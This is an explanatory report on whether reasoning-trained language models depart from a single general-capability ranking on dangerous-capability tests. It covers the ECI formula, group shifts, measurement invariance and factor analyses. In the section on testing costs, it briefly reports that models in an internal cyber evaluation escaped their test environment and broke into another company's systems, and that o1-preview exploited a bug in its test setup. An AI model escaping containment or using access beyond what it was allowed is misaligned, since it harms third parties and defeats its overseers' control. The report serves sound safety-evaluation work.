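# Whether Reasoning-Trained Models Break the One-Factor Ordering on Dangerous-Capability Tests

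## General rankings, dangerous-capability tests and reasoning models

AI developers and a few government institutes test new models for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into a computer network or helping someone without training make a pathogen. Thorough tests take weeks of expert work, so an evaluator with dozens of models can run them on only a few. A quick way to choose those few is to rank all the models by general capability, using existing results, and test the ones near the top. This works only if the general ranking roughly agrees with the one that the dangerous-capability tests would have produced. Otherwise, a model from the middle of the list may be among the best at cyberattack and go untested.

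This has been a particular worry since September 2024, when developers began training models to write out long reasoning before they answer. The new models gained much more on some tasks than on others.

### From many benchmark scores to one

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The score is usually the share of tasks a model gets right. GPQA Diamond, for example, consists of difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and SWE-bench Verified consists of software problems.

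Any one benchmark covers a narrow range of ability. Recent models all score near the maximum on WinoGrande, an old test of language understanding, while early models all score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. No one runs every model on every benchmark, either. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs. Its method fills the gaps by putting models and benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* compares this with chess, where players and puzzles can both have a rating.

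Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The formula is:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the benchmark's slope. The predicted score is 50% when C equals D, climbs towards 100% as C rises above D and falls towards zero as C drops below D. The slope sets how quickly the score changes with C.

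Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles, a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty, and multiplying by the slope gives 0.966. The predicted score is therefore 1/(1 + exp(−0.966)), or about 72%. WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, has the same difficulty but a slope of only 0.08, so the same model's predicted score is 59%. Raising the predicted score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. The prediction uses only the model's ECI. The actual score may be higher or lower, and a pattern in those gaps would be evidence against a general ranking.

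Epoch AI estimates model capabilities, benchmark difficulties and benchmark slopes together by finding values that fit the observed scores, so a benchmark counts as hard if models that do well elsewhere do badly on it. The calculation doesn't use release dates, developers or training compute. A model qualifies only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% carry little information. Epoch AI's *Overview* reports 41 benchmarks. Each ECI has a 90% interval, and when two models' intervals overlap widely, their order is uncertain.

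The index's scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, and every other score is scaled to those two. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon that the research organisation METR measures, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate.

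The index has known weaknesses as a guide to which models to test. Ho and colleagues adopted the assumption of a single number for simplicity and write that it is "of course not the case." A highly specialised model can get a low ECI despite being very good in its own field, and an evaluator would not want to miss such a model. A model can also score too high if its developers tune it to popular benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do this more aggressively.

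According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, and Epoch AI had to add 34 to build a separate cyber index. An evaluator who uses the general ECI to pick models for cyber testing is therefore extrapolating from other kinds of work. The extrapolation may be sound, since scores on very different benchmarks tend to rise together, but the general index does not test it.

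### What dangerous-capability tests measure

A dangerous-capability test measures what a model could contribute to serious harm, such as a cyberattack, the development of a weapon or mass persuasion. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies argues that an impressive skill becomes dangerous when it weakens a constraint that had kept a particular actor from causing a particular harm. On this view, a test should compare what the actor could do with the model and without it.

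The cheapest tests are knowledge questions. An evaluator asks the model about subjects such as virology or laboratory troubleshooting and compares its answers with those of experts. These tests are mainly useful for ruling danger out. The blog post *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* (2024), whose title refers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, argues that a test can do this only if it is clearly easier than the real-world threat and the model clearly fails it. A model that cannot answer textbook questions about a virus is unlikely to guide anyone through making one. Once a model passes, the test can no longer rule danger out, but a high score does not establish that the model is dangerous either. By 2025, as Musheno reports, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had found that models scored above the expert baseline on a variety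 of biology and chemistry tests.

Agent tasks come closer to real harm. The evaluator gives the model tools, such as a command line, and a goal that takes many steps to reach. In cybersecurity, the usual agent task is a capture-the-flag exercise. The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as medium risk for persuasion and bioweapons* describes this as finding and exploiting weaknesses in a computer system to obtain a hidden "flag". A program can check the flag automatically, but the evaluator also has to study the logs to interpret the result. In one such exercise, for example, OpenAI's o1-preview found a bug in the configuration of the test system itself.

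Some questions require studies with human participants, which compare how well people do with access to a model and with only the internet. Musheno describes an experiment in which non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. He also describes a trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory, which found no significant effect of AI on completing a multistage procedure. The first study measured written plans, while the second measured laboratory work, which requires more than a good plan. Still, an evaluator who had only the first result would probably have drawn a more alarming conclusion than one who had both.

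These examples show why thorough testing is expensive. A laboratory trial needs volunteers, a control group, supervised bench space and time to do the work, and its result applies only to the models tested. The 153-person trial used models from mid-2025, which were about a year old when Musheno cited it. A serious cyber test needs realistic targets on a securely isolated network. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped from their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Musheno asks Congress to pay for secure cyber ranges (closed networks built for practising attacks) and controlled biological facilities. Results also vary with the prompts, tools and time a model gets, so a single run is weak evidence of what it can do.

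Testing for dangerous capabilities also takes a lot of expert time. The system card for o1-preview, the safety report released with the model (OpenAI, 2024), describes how outside specialists in natural science, cybersecurity, attack planning and other fields probed successive versions of one model family for about six weeks, from early August to mid-September. When the evidence remains inconclusive, a developer may apply safeguards as if the model were dangerous. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* explains that the company applied its safeguards for "High" biological and chemical capability without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. An evaluator could hardly treat every model on a long list this way, so it must still choose which ones to test.

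### Reasoning training

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In the first stage of its development, pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next token in an enormous amount of text. Developers then usually refine the model with examples of good answers and human judgements of its output. By 2022, researchers had noticed that models solve more hard problems when prompted to work step by step. The text a model writes on the way to an answer is called its chain of thought.

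OpenAI made this a goal of training rather than just a prompting technique. On 12 September 2024 it released o1-preview, an early version of its o1 model. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) describes applying large-scale reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, to the chain of thought. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the problems at the first attempt, o1-preview solved 44.6% and o1 solved 74.4%. OpenAI's charts show o1's accuracy rising with more reinforcement learning and with more computation at the time of answering. OpenAI did not publish the details of the method.

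DeepSeek, a Chinese company, did publish a method. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) came out in January of that year, and Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, presented the peer-reviewed version in September. The simplest model in these papers, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, started from a pretrained model called DeepSeek-V3-Base. Training then repeated the following steps:

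1. The model receives a problem with a checkable answer, such as a mathematics question or a programming task, along with an instruction to write its reasoning first and its answer second.
2. It generates 16 attempts at the problem. Chance plays a part in the choice of each token, so the attempts differ.
3. A program checks each attempt. It compares the final answer with the known one, or runs the code on test cases, and also checks that the output has the required format. It does not judge the reasoning.
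4. The algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the group's: it subtracts the average of the 16 rewards and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0 (leaving the format aside), and that 4 of the 16 are right. The average is 0.25, so each right attempt gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.
5. The algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the tokens in above-average attempts become more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely, within limits on how far the model may move at once.

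DeepSeek ran this for 10,400 steps, with 32 problems per step and 16 attempts per problem, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. Because step 4 compares each reward with the average, the model learns nothing from a problem if all 16 attempts succeed or all fail. The method needs problems that the model solves only some of the time and that a program can mark.

During training, R1-Zero's first-attempt score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew steadily longer, although the reward did not depend on length. It began to check its work and try other approaches, and the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent in its output.

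R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese, and its reasoning was hard to read. For DeepSeek-R1, the company first fine-tuned the model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned it again on reasoning and other material, and ended with a round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model, shares the same pretrained base, so V3 and R1 are a useful pair to compare, though they differ by all of these steps and not just by reinforcement learning.

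### Inference compute and the bundle of changes

Inference compute is the computation a model uses while answering, and evaluators usually count it in tokens. Reasoning models use a lot of it. The *DeepSeek-R1* paper reports that on a set of 2024 competition problems, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens per problem and solved 61.8%, while GPT-4o wrote 711 tokens and solved 24.7%. R1 used fewer than 7,000 tokens on the simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest.

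A token budget is the maximum number of tokens a model may use on one test task. With a budget of 10,000, R1 would run out before reaching an answer on many of the hardest of these problems, while the limit would hardly affect GPT-4o. The score therefore depends partly on the budget the evaluator chooses.

The label "reasoning model" is imprecise because reinforcement learning on reasoning, much longer outputs and larger inference budgets all arrived within months of each other, between o1-preview in September 2024 and the first models of early 2025. Published comparisons often change all three at once. For example, OpenAI generally ran o1 at its maximum inference setting when comparing it with GPT-4o. These changes are also hard to separate within DeepSeek's training run for R1-Zero. At step 8,200, DeepSeek raised the limit on the model's answers from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both the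 length of the answers and the score jumped.

Some evidence separates the effects of reasoning training, long reasoning and token budget. Extra tokens did little for a model without the training. When DeepSeek let GPT-4o answer each AIME problem 64 times and took the most common answer, its score rose only from 9.3% to 13.4%. A model can also learn long reasoning without undergoing reinforcement learning itself. DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller models only on 800,000 samples generated with R1, and one with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on the same exam. In a model that already has reasoning training, changing the token budget alone changes the general score. *Interpreting ECI*, which gives an earlier edition of Epoch AI's index, lists Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 136.2 without extended reasoning and at 139.2 with a reasoning budget of 64,000 tokens. An evaluator's ranking therefore depends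 on which setting of a model it uses.

The one-factor claim is that, apart from noise, a single general score ranks models correctly on every test, including dangerous-capability tests. The objection is that reasoning training added a second dimension of capability, so reasoning models do better on some of these tests, and perhaps worse on others, than other models with the same general score.

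## What would count as breaking a one-factor ordering

A reasoning model can do surprisingly well on a cyber test and still fit the one-factor claim, because its general score may be high enough to explain the result. Someone who writes that reasoning training changed what models are good at could mean any of five things:

1. Faster progress along the same scale: general scores rise more quickly than before, and each test score rises by the amount the ECI formula predicts.
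2. A group shift on one test: reasoning models score higher, or lower, on it than other models with the same general score.
3. A different slope: the test score climbs more steeply with general capability among reasoning models than among other models, or less steeply.
4. A reversal between two particular models: the one with the lower general score gets the higher test score.
5. A second dimension: models' residuals (the gaps between actual and predicted scores) go together on several tests, so that one further ability would explain them all.

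Only faster progress leaves the ordering fully intact, but it is easy to mistake for something else. The same gain in general capability raises scores by very different amounts on different tests, so uneven gains alone are not evidence against a single factor. For example, when a model's ECI goes from 140 to 150, its predicted score rises by 48 percentage points on ARC-AGI but only 20 on WeirdML, which has a gentler slope.

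In *CurveShift*, Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in METR's data, which sort tasks by how long they take people. On tasks of 15 to 60 minutes, models' success rate rose by 6 percentage points a year before September 2024 and by 37 a year afterwards. On tasks of under a minute, progress fell from 10 points a year to roughly zero. A single rising ability can produce this pattern without any special talent for longer tasks. A calculation with one such ability and fixed task difficulties gives 39 points a year for the 15-to-60-minute tasks and 2 for the shortest ones, where models were already close to the maximum. Actual progress was clearly faster than the calculation predicted only on tasks of more than four hours, at 21 points a year against 13.

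### Equal ability, unequal scores

Psychologists have long faced a similar problem with people. If one group of students gets lower marks than another, the exam may put them at a disadvantage, or they may know less about the subject. Average marks can't show which explanation is right. It is more useful to compare students from the two groups who have the same ability.

Measurement invariance is the condition that a test relates to ability in the same way in every group. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the standard definition, which Meredith published in 1993:

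F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the test score, ξ is the ability, y is a particular level of that ability, g is the group and F is the probability distribution of the score. The equation means that once we know someone's ability, their group gives no further information about their likely score. The groups can still differ in average ability.

When a single question violates this condition, psychologists call it differential item functioning. *The Force Concept Inventory Across Continents* (2026) looks for it in a mechanics test taken by 1,016 students in South Africa and 4,750 in the United States, comparing students who have mastered the same skills. Suppose that among students with the same skills, 80% in one country and 65% in the other correctly answer a question about a puck sliding on ice. The question functions differently in the two groups, perhaps because fewer students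 in the second country have watched ice hockey. A gap that disappeared once students were matched on skill would only mean that more students in one country had learned mechanics.

Matching requires anchors, which are questions that the researcher trusts to work equally well in both groups. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, used anchors to study how translation affects tests of language models. They gave about 100 models the same questions in several languages. They chose as anchors the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages, and used these to put each language on the same scale as English. They could then see whether any other question had become harder or easier relative to the language as a whole. They traced the instability in difficulty to particular questions rather than entire languages.

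Comparing reasoning models with other models also requires anchors, which are tests on which the two groups should score the same at equal capability. The evaluator has to choose these tests and cannot prove the choice right from their data alone.

### A group term in the formula

A group shift takes one extra term in the ECI formula:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a(C − D) + d)))

The term d is zero for non-reasoning models. For reasoning models it has one value per test, positive if they do better on that test than their general score predicts and negative if they do worse.

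Suppose a test has a slope a of 0.15 and a difficulty D of 145. For a non-reasoning model with an ECI of 140, a(C − D) is −0.75 and the predicted score is 32%. For a reasoning model with the same ECI and a d of 0.6, a(C − D) + d is −0.15 and the predicted score is 46%. A non-reasoning model would need an ECI 4 points higher to get the same predicted score, since 0.6 divided by 0.15 is 4.

A non-reasoning model with an ECI of 143 has a predicted score of 43%, so the reasoning model overtakes it despite having an ECI 3 points lower. A non-reasoning model at 145 has a predicted score of 50% and stays ahead. The shift reverses the order only when a reasoning model is less than 4 points behind a non-reasoning one, and it never reorders two models of the same group. On tests with a gentler slope, the same shift can reorder models that are further apart. With d at 0.6, reasoning models gain the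 equivalent of 3 ECI points on ARC-AGI and 7.5 on WeirdML.

Meng and colleagues estimated a term like d using results for 66 models on 1,055 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive-programming problems labelled easy, medium or hard. They first estimated each model's ability from the easy and medium problems alone, which served as the anchors. Then they held that estimate fixed and checked whether models released from September 2024 onwards did better on the hard problems than it predicted. The newer models did better by about 0.40 in the units of d, which is enough to raise the share of hard problems solved from 18% to 25%.

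That estimate assumes that the hard problems have the same slope as the others. When the researchers tried to estimate the slope and the shift together, the result was unstable, and the shift changed sign depending on where the calculation started. So they fixed the slope of the hard problems at several values. At their best estimate, 0.83 times the slope of the easy and medium problems, the shift was 0.74. They led with the more cautious 0.40. The shift would disappear only if the slope for hard problems were about 1.2 times that of the others.

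The slope may also differ between groups of models. If the difficulty is 145 for both groups, but the slope is 0.15 for non-reasoning models and 0.25 for reasoning models, then a reasoning model does worse than a non-reasoning one at an ECI of 140 (22% against 32%) and better at 150 (78% against 68%). An evaluator who averaged over both levels would find no shift, although the general ranking would be wrong in opposite directions at the two levels.

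Guessing can create a false difference of this kind. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) analyzed the scores of 1,000 models on a multiple-choice test. Weak models already scored close to the 25% that guessing gives, so they had little accuracy to lose as science and mathematics questions required more steps of reasoning. Stronger models therefore seemed to lose accuracy much faster. The correlation between a model's ability and its loss of accuracy had a magnitude of 0.77 across all the models and 0.40 without the weaker half.

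The assumed shape of the curve can also mislead. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that the ECI assumes the same S-shaped curve for every benchmark, varying only in position and steepness. If scores on a cyber test climb faster near the top than this curve allows, the best models will all beat their predictions. Most of those models are reasoning models, so the poor fit could look like a group shift. To tell the two apart, an evaluator needs non-reasoning models with equally high general scores.

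### Two models, or several tests

A reversal between two particular models is the easiest departure from a one-factor ordering to find, but also the weakest evidence against it. On a test with 40 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so if one model scores 46% and another 43%, their order could easily change on a second run. Reversals caused by such noise are consistent with a one-factor ordering.

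Even a repeatable reversal may have nothing to do with reasoning training. Ho and colleagues examined the residuals in the data behind the ECI and found that on SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its general score predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the two companies optimise for different things. An evaluator who compared one model from each company on one test might mistake the effect of some other choice by a developer for an effect of reasoning training.

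A second dimension is a larger claim than any of these, and it needs another term in the formula:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a(C − D) + bR)))

R is a second ability, with one value for each model, and b is the weight that a test gives to it. The group shift is a special case where R is 1 for reasoning models and 0 for all others, so b equals d. If R can take any value, it can also reorder reasoning models among themselves.

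The evidence for R would be that models tend to deviate from their predicted scores in the same direction on different tests. For example, models that scored higher than predicted on a cyber test would also tend to score higher than predicted on a test of planning chemical syntheses, and likewise for lower scores. If the residuals on the two tests were unrelated, they would reflect peculiarities of each test, and no second number could correct the ranking for both.

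Residuals can be correlated simply because the tests are too alike. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes groups of logic problems that share a hidden structure, so a model with the right trick for one solves many of the others. Similarly, two sets of hacking exercises built around the same software flaws could have correlated residuals, but the second ability would just be knowledge of those flaws.

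A second principal component is also not enough to show that the ordering has broken. A principal component is a weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, so it can reflect noise from individual benchmarks, as *One Capability or Many?* (2026) explains. A common-factor model avoids this because its factors represent only the variation that benchmarks share.

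The second ability may also be closely related to the first. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes statistical models in which abilities such as mathematics and reasoning are distinct but correlated. If C and R are very strongly correlated across AI models, R can be a separate ability and still change the ranks of only a few of them.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case that reasoning models break the general ranking on dangerous-capability tests has three premises:

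1. Reasoning training raised performance unevenly, by more on some tests and less on others than a single rising ability would explain.
2. Dangerous-capability tests weigh those gains differently from the general index.
3. The resulting difference is larger than noise and the effects of token budgets.

If all three premises are true, the general ranking misplaces some models. An evaluator might then overlook a dangerous reasoning model if d is positive on a cyber test, or a dangerous non-reasoning model if d is negative. The three premises are enough to establish a group shift, but to establish a second dimension, an advocate would also have to show that the residuals are correlated across several dangerous-capability tests.

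Reasoning training rewards correct answers, an objective different from predicting text, which is a reason to expect the uneven gains of the first premise. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) gives a reason not to expect them. It suggests that a single ability may be adequate for language models because they all learn mainly by predicting internet text. However, Sühr and colleagues argue that measurement invariance between language models "cannot be taken for granted" when developers fine-tune them to different degrees on different data. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) also found that the dominant factor in the scores of openly available models appeared to be a proxy for their number of parameters. Reasoning training raises scores without adding parameters, so it could well disturb an ordering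 that came mostly from size.

The LiveCodeBench result directly supports the first premise, but only for hard programming problems. It also compares newer models with older ones, and only 32 of the 66 models had reasoning training. Among the newer models, those with the training had an additional advantage of about 0.29 on hard problems. The same estimate was slightly negative in an earlier, less complete sample, and Meng and colleagues treat it as exploratory. Precise comparisons at equal general capability would refute the premise if d were close to zero on tests of many kinds.

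Evidence from programming contests cannot establish the second premise. Reasoning training might raise a cyber score by exactly as much as the increase in ECI predicts, even if it helps much less on a test of factual recall. Evaluators could then still use the general ranking to choose models for cyber testing. To test the premise, an evaluator needs dangerous-capability results from reasoning and non-reasoning models of similar ECI. Values of d close to zero on these tests would refute the premise, even if the shifts on other tests were large.

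The third premise involves more than statistical error. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (Federiakin, 2025) lists the explanations a test developer must rule out before concluding that one person has less of an ability than another: the test may measure something else, the difference may be random, or it may come from irrelevant conditions. For language models, these conditions include the token budget, the number of attempts and the software that connects a model to its tools. Meng and colleagues used LiveCodeBench partly because models answer its problems without such software. In METR's data, the newer models almost always ran with newer software, so the extra progress on the longest tasks may come partly from the models and partly from the software.

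Their result also depends heavily on the choice of models. The 95% interval for the shift runs from 0.16 to 0.67 when it accounts only for the selection of problems, but it includes zero when it also accounts for the selection of developers. Without OpenAI's models, the shift fell from 0.45 to 0.15 (both figures before a small correction for bias). The shift is therefore a poor basis for predicting how another company's models will do.

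An evaluator could refute the third premise by repeating the tests with equal budgets and tools and finding that d is close to zero, with a narrow interval. A wide interval that included zero would leave the question open. A shift can also be real but too small to matter. If d is equivalent to half an ECI point and the models near the cut-off for testing are 3 points apart, the evaluator will choose the same models whether or not they account for d.

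### Hard cases

Suppose reasoning training improves a model's mathematics and coding by as much as 6 extra ECI points would, and its chemistry by as much as 2 would. If the index consists almost entirely of mathematics and coding benchmarks, the model's ECI rises by 6. On a chemistry test with a slope of 0.15, the model then scores as if its ECI were 4 points lower, so d is −0.6 even though its chemistry improved. If the index gives the two kinds of test equal weight, the same model's ECI rises by 4, and d is −0.3 on the chemistry test and +0.3 on a coding test with the same slope.

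The size and sign of a group shift therefore depend on the index. The difference between the two tests is 0.6 with either index, so it is better evidence that the gains were uneven. For choosing models, however, the relevant d is the one measured against the index the evaluator uses. Meng and colleagues found the same dependence within a single benchmark. The shift on hard problems was 0.72 when they estimated ability from easy problems alone and 0.32 when they used only medium ones, again before correction.

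The real index may have absorbed some of the reasoning gain in this way. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* notes that many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared around the same time as the first reasoning models. Benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks, as we would expect if the fit had attributed part of the gain to the models' general capability and part to the benchmarks. The essay calls this evidence "far from conclusive", and newer benchmarks may have steeper slopes for other reasons.

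A saturated test can hide a shift. On a test with a difficulty of 120, the model with an ECI of 140 has a predicted score of 95% without reasoning training and 97% with a d of 0.6. If the test has 40 tasks, that difference is less than one task, whereas the same d adds between five and six on the test with a difficulty of 145. Very hard tests can also hide a shift, so equal scores on very easy or very hard tests are not evidence against a group shift.

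In the last case, every current model in the ranking is a reasoning model. They all have the same d on a given test, so d doesn't affect their order. It acts like a change in the test's difficulty. With a slope of 0.15 and a d of 0.6, a test with a difficulty of 145 behaves like one with a difficulty of 141. This shift would still make forecasts based on older models wrong, but an evaluator choosing among current models could ignore it.

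By then it is also hard to measure. Meng and colleagues note that developers no longer offer the leading models from before September 2024, so no one can run them on a new test. They checked a set of 2025 mathematics contests and found at most two of the older models in each, too few for a comparison. Switching off reasoning in a current model doesn't make it a substitute for the older ones, because it has still had the reasoning training.

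A second dimension could remain even when there is no longer a contrast between reasoning-trained models and others. Developers use different amounts of reasoning training and different problems, so R may still vary among reasoning models, and a general ranking of those models could still put them in the wrong order on cyberattack or chemistry tests. To find out, an evaluator would have to compare the same models' residuals on several tests.

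## How many dimensions general benchmark scores show

Researchers were looking for a second dimension in general benchmark scores before reasoning models existed. They put the scores in a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark, and ask how few numbers per model can reproduce it. The published answers range from one to four, depending on the method and on which models and benchmarks are included. None of the extra dimensions clearly separates reasoning models from the rest, but most of the studies could easily have missed such a split.

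### Components, factors and ranks

Principal component analysis usually starts by rescaling every benchmark to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Each component is then a weighted sum of the rescaled scores:

component = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

Here z₁ is the model's rescaled score on benchmark 1, w₁ is that benchmark's weight, and n is the number of benchmarks. The squared weights must add up to 1. The first component captures the most variance, and each later one captures the most of what remains. With ten benchmarks, the first component would capture all of the variance if the scores were perfectly correlated, and each component would capture about 10% if the scores were unrelated and came from a very large number of models.

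In a small table, the first component explains more than 10% of the variance by chance alone. To allow for this, researchers run a parallel analysis. They generate random tables of the same shape and keep only the real components that are larger than the random ones.

Factor analysis starts from an assumption about where the scores come from. With a single factor, the assumption is:

z = λg + e

Here g is the model's level on the factor, λ is the benchmark's loading and e is everything specific to that benchmark, including noise. The squared loading is the share of the benchmark's variance that comes from the factor. If the assumption is right, the correlation between two benchmarks equals the product of their loadings. Two benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72. If they correlate at 0.85 instead, they share something besides the factor, and the table may need another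 factor.

Both methods work best on a full table, but most benchmark tables consist mainly of gaps. Matrix completion copes with gaps by treating the count of dimensions as a prediction problem:

1. Hide some of the known scores.
2. Give each model r numbers and each benchmark r weights. The predicted score is the sum of the r products, and r is called the rank.
3. Adjust the numbers and weights until the predictions fit the visible scores.
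4. Compare the predictions with the hidden scores.
5. Repeat with other values of r and keep the one with the smallest error.

Predictions miss real patterns if the rank is too low and fit noise if it is too high, so the best rank depends on how much data there is. Even if a third ability is real, including it can make the predictions worse when the table has too few scores to estimate it.

A dimension can also explain little of the variance in the whole table but much of it on a few tests. Suppose a table has 40 benchmarks, and a second ability explains half of the variance on two of them and none on the other 38. It then explains only 2.5% of the total variance, which a researcher would probably dismiss as noise, but it would reorder many models on those two benchmarks. This could be true of cyber tests, since the general ECI includes hardly any of them.

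### Counts from before reasoning models

In 2023 Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a broad collection of language-model tests. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) summarises their result as three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. In 2024 Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 benchmarks from a public leaderboard of open models and found a single general factor that accounted for 85% of the variance.

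*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied principal component analysis to the scores of 77 pretrained models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and languages other than English, and less than 1% of the scores were missing. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance and was roughly an average of all eight benchmarks. The second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mainly programming. Together, the three explained about 97% of the variance.

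Ruan and colleagues call the second component, which contrasts mathematics and coding with the remaining benchmarks, "reasoning capability". Reasoning training did not produce it, because they finished collecting models on 1 September 2024, eleven days before OpenAI released o1-preview. A similar component in today's data would therefore not be evidence that reasoning training had created it.

They also tested whether the components predict how well models perform as agents, which is closer to what an evaluator of dangerous capabilities needs. They computed three components for chat models from ordinary benchmarks, then fitted S-shaped curves that predict scores on two collections of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard, from these components, leaving out the top 10% of models on each. The curves fitted to the weaker models accurately predicted the scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench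 and of GPT-4 on AgentBoard.

This helps anyone who wants to rank models without running expensive tests, but it supports describing each model with a few numbers rather than one. The predictions used three components, which worked best in most of the experiments, and weighted a programming benchmark heavily. In addition, only the top one or two models on each list were held out, and strong models of that period were strong at nearly everything.

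Another of their experiments is an early sign that how a model answers can change what a test measures. They predicted the same models' scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, first with direct answers and then with prompts to reason step by step. The predictions relied much more on general knowledge and programming with step-by-step reasoning, so the relation between this test and the components depended on the prompt.

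### One large factor, and how release dates can produce it

The single factor also appears in data that include newer models. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, ran a factor analysis on 156 models and ten current benchmarks, using scores from the company Artificial Analysis. They chose benchmarks with scores for more than 100 models because smaller samples make factor analysis unreliable. Burnell and colleagues' sample of 29 models falls below that threshold.

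Parallel analysis indicated one factor, which explained 75% of the variance. The loadings ranged from 0.94 for GPQA Diamond (89% of its variance) to 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam (59%), a collection of very hard questions from many academic fields. Agent benchmarks were in between. Terminal-Bench, in which models work through a command line, had a loading of 0.83.

One number summarises these ten benchmarks well, but the analysis pools all 156 models, so it doesn't show whether that number works equally well for reasoning models and others. It also covers only abilities that popular benchmarks measure. When Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a visual pattern test adapted from human psychology, the scores had almost no correlation (0.09) with the models' average on general benchmarks. They correlated strongly (0.87) with scores on ARC-AGI-2, another set of visual puzzles, although only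 six models had taken both.

Rank correlations lead to a similar conclusion and require no assumption about how the scores are distributed. They measure how similarly two benchmarks rank the models, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Epoch AI reports a median of 0.73 across pairs of benchmarks. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, two benchmarks with this correlation agree on which of two models is better about 77% of the time. The summary of the analysis gives a median of 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two in mathematics, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds. The detailed description reverses the two figures. The summary's version is more plausible, and the difference is modest either way.

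These correlations have a serious weakness as evidence for a single ability. Almost everything about language models has improved with time, so a table that covers several years will show strong correlations even between unrelated abilities. Here is an invented example with eight models and two tests:

| Model | Released | Coding | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 35 | 35 |
| B | 2023 | 35 | 25 |
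| C | 2023 | 25 | 35 |
| D | 2023 | 25 | 25 |
| E | 2026 | 65 | 65 |
| F | 2026 | 65 | 55 |
| G | 2026 | 55 | 65 |
| H | 2026 | 55 | 55 |

Among the four models from 2023, coding and chemistry scores are uncorrelated. Of the two good coders, one is good at chemistry and one is not. The same is true of the four models from 2026. Yet across all eight models, the correlation is 0.9 and the first principal component explains 95% of the variance. In either year alone, the first component would explain only 50%, the least possible with two tests. An evaluator in 2026 who saw the 95% figure and used coding scores to choose which of the four new models to test for chemistry would do no better than choosing at random.

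The same artefact can hide an uneven gain from reasoning training. Suppose all the 2026 models are reasoning models, none of the 2023 models are, and the newer group is ahead by 40 points in coding but only 20 in chemistry. The first component still holds 93% of the variance. The two groups differ along a single line, which becomes the general-capability component, so the uneven gain produces no second component. The gain would show up separately only if the models also differed along another line, for instance if some of the older models were better than others at both tests by equal amounts.

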